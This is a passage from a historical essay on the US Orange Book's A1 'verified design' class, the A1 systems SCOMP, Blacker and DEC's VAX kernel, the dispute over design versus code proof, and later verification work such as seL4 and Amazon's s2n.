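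The centre's staff and advisers then turned Nibaldi's levels into official criteria. Some people at Mitre wanted developers to choose requirements separately for each application. Schell argued for a few strictly ordered classes, because procurement officers knew how to specify purchases but not how to compare technical designs. Schell won, and Daniel Edwards labelled the classes with letters and numbers modelled on bond ratings.

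The first public draft, of May 1982, had at the top a class A2, "Verified Implementation", which called for a machine-checkable method of showing that the actual system conformed to its verified specification. The drafters gave examples of systems that might fit each of the other classes but had none for A2, which they described as well beyond the state of the art.

MacKenzie and Pottinger write that people expected the department to add an A2 class eventually, and that it never did. But according to Lipner, A2 was in all three drafts, and the drafters took it out before they published the Orange Book in August 1983. Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist at the time, says they saw no sense in defining a class that nobody could meet and that they would have to redefine if code proof ever became practical. They replaced it with a page headed "Beyond Class (A1)", about what future systems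 might need. At least one later contract required an A2 product anyway, so that the product would not become obsolete. In 1989 A1 was still the most trusted class that the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) had defined.

The best figures on how much work code proof took come from the Encrypted Packet Interface, one of the few early verification projects to be completed. The team verified a program of just over 4,000 lines with Gypsy, a system that Donald Good had developed at the University of Texas. W. D. Young and J. McHugh, whom MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, estimated from this project that a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps 2 to 6 lines per working day. They thought there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

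At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines, about the size of the one in the first system to earn an A1 rating, would take:

- at 6 lines a day, 10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,667 working days, or about 8 person-years of 220 days each
- at 2 lines a day, 10,000 / 2 = 5,000 working days, or about 23 person-years

This estimate assumes that a kernel is no harder to verify, line for line, than a packet interface less than half its size. It also assumes that nobody changes the code during the proof, and it leaves out trusted programs outside the kernel. All three make the estimate too low, and UCLA's experience suggests that the first assumption is doubtful.

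Even so, the estimate suggests that code proof was possible but expensive. If 200 specialists had done nothing else, they could have verified between 9 and 26 such kernels a year. The harder problem was commercial, because a manufacturer would have had to pay for those years of scarce labour on each product, and again whenever it changed the kernel. Young and McHugh published their figures in 1987, so the drafters cannot have relied on them, but the figures fit Schaefer's account of why A2 was dropped.

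### What A1 demanded

The Department of Defense (1985) made the Orange Book a department standard in December 1985. The book defines seven classes, each of which includes the requirements of those below it.

| Class | Name | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None: for systems that fail evaluation for a higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can protect their own files from one another |
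| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins and records of what each user does |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Classification labels, and mandatory control over a defined set of users and files |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal security model, mandatory control over everything, and attention to covert channels |
| B3 | Security domains | A system simple enough to analyse that meets the reference monitor conditions, with a "convincing argument" that its specification fits the model |
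| A1 | Verified design | The same functions as B3, with formal specification and proof of the design |

The Department of Defense set five criteria for verifying an A1 design:

1. The developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, with a mathematical proof that the model is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
2. The developer must write a formal top-level specification of what the trusted computing base does, including the hardware that keeps programs apart.
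3. The developer must show that this specification is consistent with the model, formally where verification tools exist and informally elsewhere.
4. The developer must show informally that the hardware and software match the specification, element by element.
5. The developer must use formal analysis to look for covert channels, though informal methods are enough for timing channels, and must justify any channels that remain.

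Only the fourth criterion connects the proof to the running system, and it does not require that connection to be proved. The evaluators also tested the finished product for at least three months and devised at least 25 attacks of their own. To check the code, A1 still relied on the kind of testing that Schell had wanted a mathematical model to replace.

### The dispute over design proof

Boyer had worked on PSOS and had left SRI by 1985. That year, he and Moore attacked this arrangement in an article on program verification. They wrote that nobody should trust a program with a verified design until someone had shown that the running program implemented the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the formal specifications. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Defense Department had published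 standards authorising it.

They were describing something that had really happened on Autodin II, which Clark Weissman's employer, the System Development Corporation, had worked on. Weissman later recalled that the programmers there could not understand the formal specifications, let alone prove them, so the company brought in skilled mathematicians. The specification and the code were in a race to finish, "and code won". The programmers departed from the detailed design without updating it, and in the end the mathematicians were deriving the formal specification from the code. A proof about such a specification comes too late to guide the design, and it establishes nothing about the code unless the specification describes the code accurately, which nobody had proved.

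Boyer and Moore were also right that a design proof cannot show that the code is correct, as the example of the forgotten categories illustrates. The Department of Defense nevertheless wrote of the trusted computing base (TCB) that A1 analysis gave a "high degree of assurance that the TCB is correctly implemented". Any assurance about the code had to come from the informal comparison and the tests. Though not mathematical proof, these provide some assurance, and Boyer and Moore's word "travesty" is unfair to a team that did them carefully.

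Neumann defended design proof in a 1994 interview. He thought it unrealistic to prove a whole system from the hardware up, because by the time evaluators had finished with one version, the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead. He considered code proofs "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He saw finding flaws as the real purpose of attempting a proof, and said that the quickest benefit came from showing that a design was no good.

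He was right about where to start, because proving that a program faithfully implements a specification that lets any user declassify any file would waste several person-years. Even an unfinished proof can also expose a bad design before anyone has written the code, when the design is still easy to change. But this works only if the developers write the specification before the code, which the System Development Corporation failed to do on Autodin II.

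Neumann's argument about new versions is weaker as a defence of A1, because a new version can change the design too. Designs usually change less often than code, so a design proof should last longer, but the rating still applied to a particular version of a product. If the purpose of proof is to find flaws, a finished design proof is evidence of a careful search for mistakes in the design. The A1 rating did not mean that someone had proven the product secure.

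## A1 systems, their market and later verdicts, 1985 to 2026

### Three attempts at A1

Honeywell earned the first A1 rating with its Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). The company had designed the machine to handle terminals for the kernel-based Multics, which lost its funding in 1976. ARPA then helped pay Honeywell to finish SCOMP as a separate computer with a Unix-like operating system. The kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and trusted programs outside the kernel added about 10,000 lines of C.

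Engineers verified the kernel with SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology, the method behind PSOS. According to *Trusted Software Verification* (1985), researchers knew much less about verifying the trusted programs outside a kernel, and these programs made up half of SCOMP's trusted code. Terry Benzel, who worked on the evaluation and whom MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, complained that the tools were slow and could not fully process a complex specification, so people had to do tedious analysis by hand.

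Sources differ on whether SCOMP's A1 rating dates from 1984 or 1985. Honeywell asked for the evaluation in the summer of 1982, and *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) described it as still under way. MacKenzie and Pottinger give 1985, the year of the final report, *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985), which is dated 23 September. But in January 1985 Glass had told a mailing list, in *Unix (In)Security*, that the centre had already certified SCOMP as A1. Lipner counts three evaluations in 1984, and the centre's report numbers account for only two others that year, so his third must be SCOMP. The centre probably awarded the rating around the end of 1984 and published its report months later. The report did not guarantee that the system was free of implementation flaws.

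The System Development Corporation began Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Defense Data Network, in 1984. On Autodin II its programmers had got ahead of its mathematicians, so this time the company brought the two groups together, teaching the programmers the formal notation and training the mathematicians on the programming tools. It also made the mathematicians responsible for checking every specification and design document, and later the code. Clark Weissman recalled that they spent many hours reading code and found problems early. On average they wrote and proved each specification about three times before it had the right level of detail.

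Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Its team structure partly answered Boyer and Moore, because the people who proved the design also read the code, though reading code does not prove it correct. The design proof also left out an important part of the system, its encryption. Weissman's team found no working example of a formal specification for encryption equipment, and decided that proving both the encryption and the separation of security levels was beyond the state of the art and more than A1 required.

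The largest of the three projects was the Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC's) security kernel for its VAX computers. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe it as a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Customers could keep running DEC's ordinary operating systems inside these virtual machines. DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but full field testing outside the company began only in late 1989.

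By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, roughly five times the size of SCOMP's. The team said it was capable of receiving an A1 rating, and the field test went well. But the centre could not award the rating without a formal top-level specification. The team never finished the specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, and DEC cancelled the project in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager who made that decision, later wrote the history of the Orange Book.

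Few other manufacturers achieved an A1 rating. Lipner's table of evaluations from 1984 to 1998 has 76 entries, some for new versions of the same product. Sixty entries are at C2 or B1 and only four at A1. NSA's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992) lists just two completed A1 evaluations, SCOMP and a network server from Boeing. Blacker is missing from the catalogue, perhaps because it was made for one government network and not for general sale, so Lipner's four probably exclude it too.

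### Endorsed tools and export controls

A manufacturer seeking an A1 rating had to use one of three verification tools that the centre had endorsed: Gypsy, SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology or the System Development Corporation's Formal Development Methodology. Developers had to convert each endorsed tool to run on the centre's Multics system, which took considerable effort at a time when programmers elsewhere were moving to stand-alone machines. Endorsement also made the tools subject to export controls, so some theorem provers counted as auxiliary military equipment.

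Stephen Walker, who had campaigned for an open centre, compared the tools to oak trees with vines growing up around them. He said of the officials responsible that "without actually advancing the technology at all, they basically submerged it". He was hardly neutral, because he had founded a computer security company after leaving government. But the tools badly needed improvement, as Benzel's complaints show, and the conversion took up months that their developers could have spent making them faster.

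### The vicious circle

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a "vicious circle" in the market for highly secure systems. With the details of the A1 projects filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A manufacturer spends years designing a system and proving the design, and the centre spends more years evaluating it. DEC took about eight years to get from the first idea to a full field test.
2. Ordinary computers improve in the meantime. By 1989 the VAX models that DEC's kernel ran on were slow and costly beside the company's newest machines. DEC had left out support for Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers, to save time. Many customers had also given up time-sharing for workstations.
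3. Buyers choose the cheaper and newer product. Chuck Bonneau of Honeywell recalled government requests for proposals that implied strong security, until officials waived the requirements or watered them down.
4. With few sales, each unit has to recover more of the development cost. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even.
5. The manufacturer leaves the proof out of its next product, or leaves the market.

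When Honeywell planned a version of SCOMP for newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be for an A1 system than for a B3 one. They answered 5 percent at best, so Honeywell did no more formal work and aimed for B3. By January 1992 the successor, the XTS-200, was in formal evaluation at that level.

The figure is only a marketing estimate that Bonneau remembered in a 1993 interview, but it is informative because A1 and B3 required the same security functions. The comparison therefore isolates demand for A1's extra assurance, most of which came from formal specification and proof. A 5 percent increase on sales of 30 machines would be one or two more machines.

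Export controls shrank the market further. DEC's team expected State Department restrictions to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The restrictions applied to B3 systems as well as A1, so a manufacturer could not avoid them by giving up the formal proof that A1 required. The government had reason to restrict these exports, because a foreign power that bought a secure American computer would be harder to spy on.

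Schaefer recalls that when Multics was the only B2 system on the centre's list, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2, on the grounds that a requirement only one product could meet was anticompetitive. Other customers demanded A1 for sites where every user was cleared for almost everything and B1 would have been enough. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any of the products it had rated.

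The centre eventually focused on the lower classes, under the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the number of C2 evaluations rose. But C2 does not require mandatory controls or proof.

### Networks, banks and Europe

Networks raised problems that faster evaluation would not have solved. Researchers had developed the theory for one large computer shared by many people, and in a network it was often unclear what to count as a subject and what as an object. Blacker's designers repeatedly had to go back to first principles. Networks also involved communications security, whose specialists had different habits from those in computer security. Weissman kept most of Blacker's staff at low clearances and its system specifications unclassified so that colleagues could review them, but officials delayed publication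 of his own paper on the project for four years.

Banks looked like promising customers, but they worried less about disclosure than about integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised changes to data. The no-write-down rule does not stop a clerk from altering a balance at the clerk's own level. Businesses also had no clearances for mandatory controls to enforce. Most civilian buyers wanted the functions of the C classes and were content with the modest assurance that came with them.

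European governments objected to the Orange Book because each class combined a set of functions with a degree of assurance. A manufacturer therefore could not get a high rating for a simple device that did one thing very reliably. For example, a filter that passes messages in only one direction might be small enough to prove correct, but A1 would also require auditing, individual logins and everything else in B3. The Europeans rated functions and assurance separately, so that manufacturers could apply proof to simple systems. The international Common Criteria of 1996 largely followed the European approach, but also allow "protection profiles", which combine functions and assurance for a particular use.

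Walker thought this gave buyers too much choice and that people would "get hurt real bad". The European criticism was sound about proof, since even proving a design had been a struggle on systems the size of SCOMP. But separating the two scales did not make evaluation effective. Lipner reports that products evaluated under the Common Criteria fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American scheme stopped evaluating operating systems broadly and limited itself to testing specified features.

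### Lipner and Schaefer

Lipner (2015) recommends MacKenzie and Pottinger's account of the A1 systems and the difficulties their makers faced, but judges the Orange Book more harshly than they do. He credits it with making manufacturers pay attention to security, but says that it diverted researchers into "blind alleys", among them mandatory security and its formal models. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls. Military users had trouble with them too. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with multilevel electronic mail, a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable.

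Schaefer still defends the seven fixed classes and calls the Common Criteria "swollen and confusing". He faults the way the centre wrote and applied its rules. The drafters thought their wording was precise, but they often disagreed when evaluators asked them what a term meant. The centre treated each ruling as case law, and rulings could take from weeks to years. They tended to add requirements, which Schaefer calls "criteria creep". Experienced developers preferred building systems to inspecting other people's, so the centre hired recent graduates, whom manufacturers considered too inexperienced to advise them.

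Schaefer's best example is KVM/370, the kernel for IBM's System/370 computers. The first draft of the criteria named it as a candidate for A1, and it met the A1 requirements for architecture and verification. But several people could share one of its virtual machines, and the kernel could not tell them apart, so it failed the much lower requirements to identify individual users. Under the all-or-nothing rules it would have received a D. Schaefer thinks more A1 products might have appeared if the drafters had said which requirements mattered most, a view that is in tension with his defence of all-or-nothing classes.

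Each man has a stake in his explanation, since Lipner cancelled the VAX kernel and Schaefer helped write the classes. For the A1 systems, the evidence about demand supports Lipner's explanation. Clearer rules would have shortened the first step of the circle, and Schaefer knew of projects that died because their hardware became obsolete during evaluation. But Honeywell already had its A1 rating when its marketing staff put the value of another at 5 percent, so delay cannot explain their estimate.

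Lipner's "blind alleys" claim is too strong, however. Weak sales show that few customers wanted military clearances on their computers, but they don't show that mandatory control is useless. Android phones, for example, have enforced mandatory rules through SELinux since 2014, mainly to confine programs rather than to separate secret from unclassified files. Formal models of security also proved useful later, in the proofs about a kernel called seL4.

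### Proof after 1997

MacKenzie and Pottinger wrote that formal verification had "remained frozen" at the level of design. That was accurate in 1997 and for about a decade afterwards. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) then proved that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C implement its specification. Heiser and Elphinstone describe seL4 as the first operating-system kernel whose implementation was completely formally verified.

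The proof took about 20 person-years, including about nine on reusable tools and libraries. At 220 working days a year, that is 8,700 lines in 4,400 days, or about 2 lines a day, the bottom of the 2-to-6-line range that specialists had estimated in 1987. Researchers could now prove the code of a whole kernel, but not much faster than before. They kept the kernel small, with device drivers and file systems outside it.

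Their results support both sides of the old dispute over design proof. Use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects before the code proof began in earnest, and the proof found another 144. Boyer and Moore were therefore right that a proven design can leave many errors in the program. But none of the 144 was a flaw in the algorithms, because the team had already verified a detailed design. Most were slips such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, which supports Neumann's view that design proof catches the deeper mistakes.

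The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. By 2013 researchers had extended it to the machine code for one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They had also proved a form of noninterference for suitably configured systems, though this proof did not cover timing channels.

MacKenzie and Pottinger also expected leadership in verification to pass from security to safety-critical systems, and Europe to play a larger part. Their prediction soon came true. In 1998 Paris opened a driverless Métro line whose engineers had proved that its safety-critical software met their specification. The proof assumed that the specification described safe operation. But security did not fall behind for good, as seL4 shows, and later work often served both security and safety.

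ARPA's successor, DARPA, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012. Its researchers put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and wrote important components in languages designed to rule out memory errors. In 2015 a tiger team was given access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to attack the rest, but could not disrupt its operation. The proofs covered the kernel's isolation of programs and certain properties of selected components, and they assumed working hardware and a correct configuration. Nobody proved that the whole helicopter was secure, and the failed attack could not establish this either, a limitation of tiger teams that Schell had pointed out.

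MacKenzie and Pottinger said only that there was no immediate likelihood of commercial demand. That demand came more than a decade later, from companies that wanted to find faults in their own systems rather than from customers asking for a rating. In 2011, Amazon's engineers began writing formal specifications of their storage and database services and using a program to search the possible states for errors. This checked the designs, in configurations small enough to search, but not the running code.

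Amazon later proved code as well. In *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n*, Chudnov, Collins, Cook and colleagues (2018) proved that parts of the company's encryption software implement their cryptographic specifications. Their tools repeat the proofs automatically whenever a programmer changes the code, which largely answers Neumann's objection that a product will have changed by the time anyone has proved it. The result covers only those parts of the software and depends on the tools and the compiler working correctly.

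The cost of expert labour, which had kept code proof out of A1, began to fall once AI models could write machine-checkable proofs about existing software. A separate program checks each proof, so users do not have to trust the model that wrote it, but they still have to read the theorem to see what it covers. For example, a theorem might show that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs or whether the program computes the right answer.
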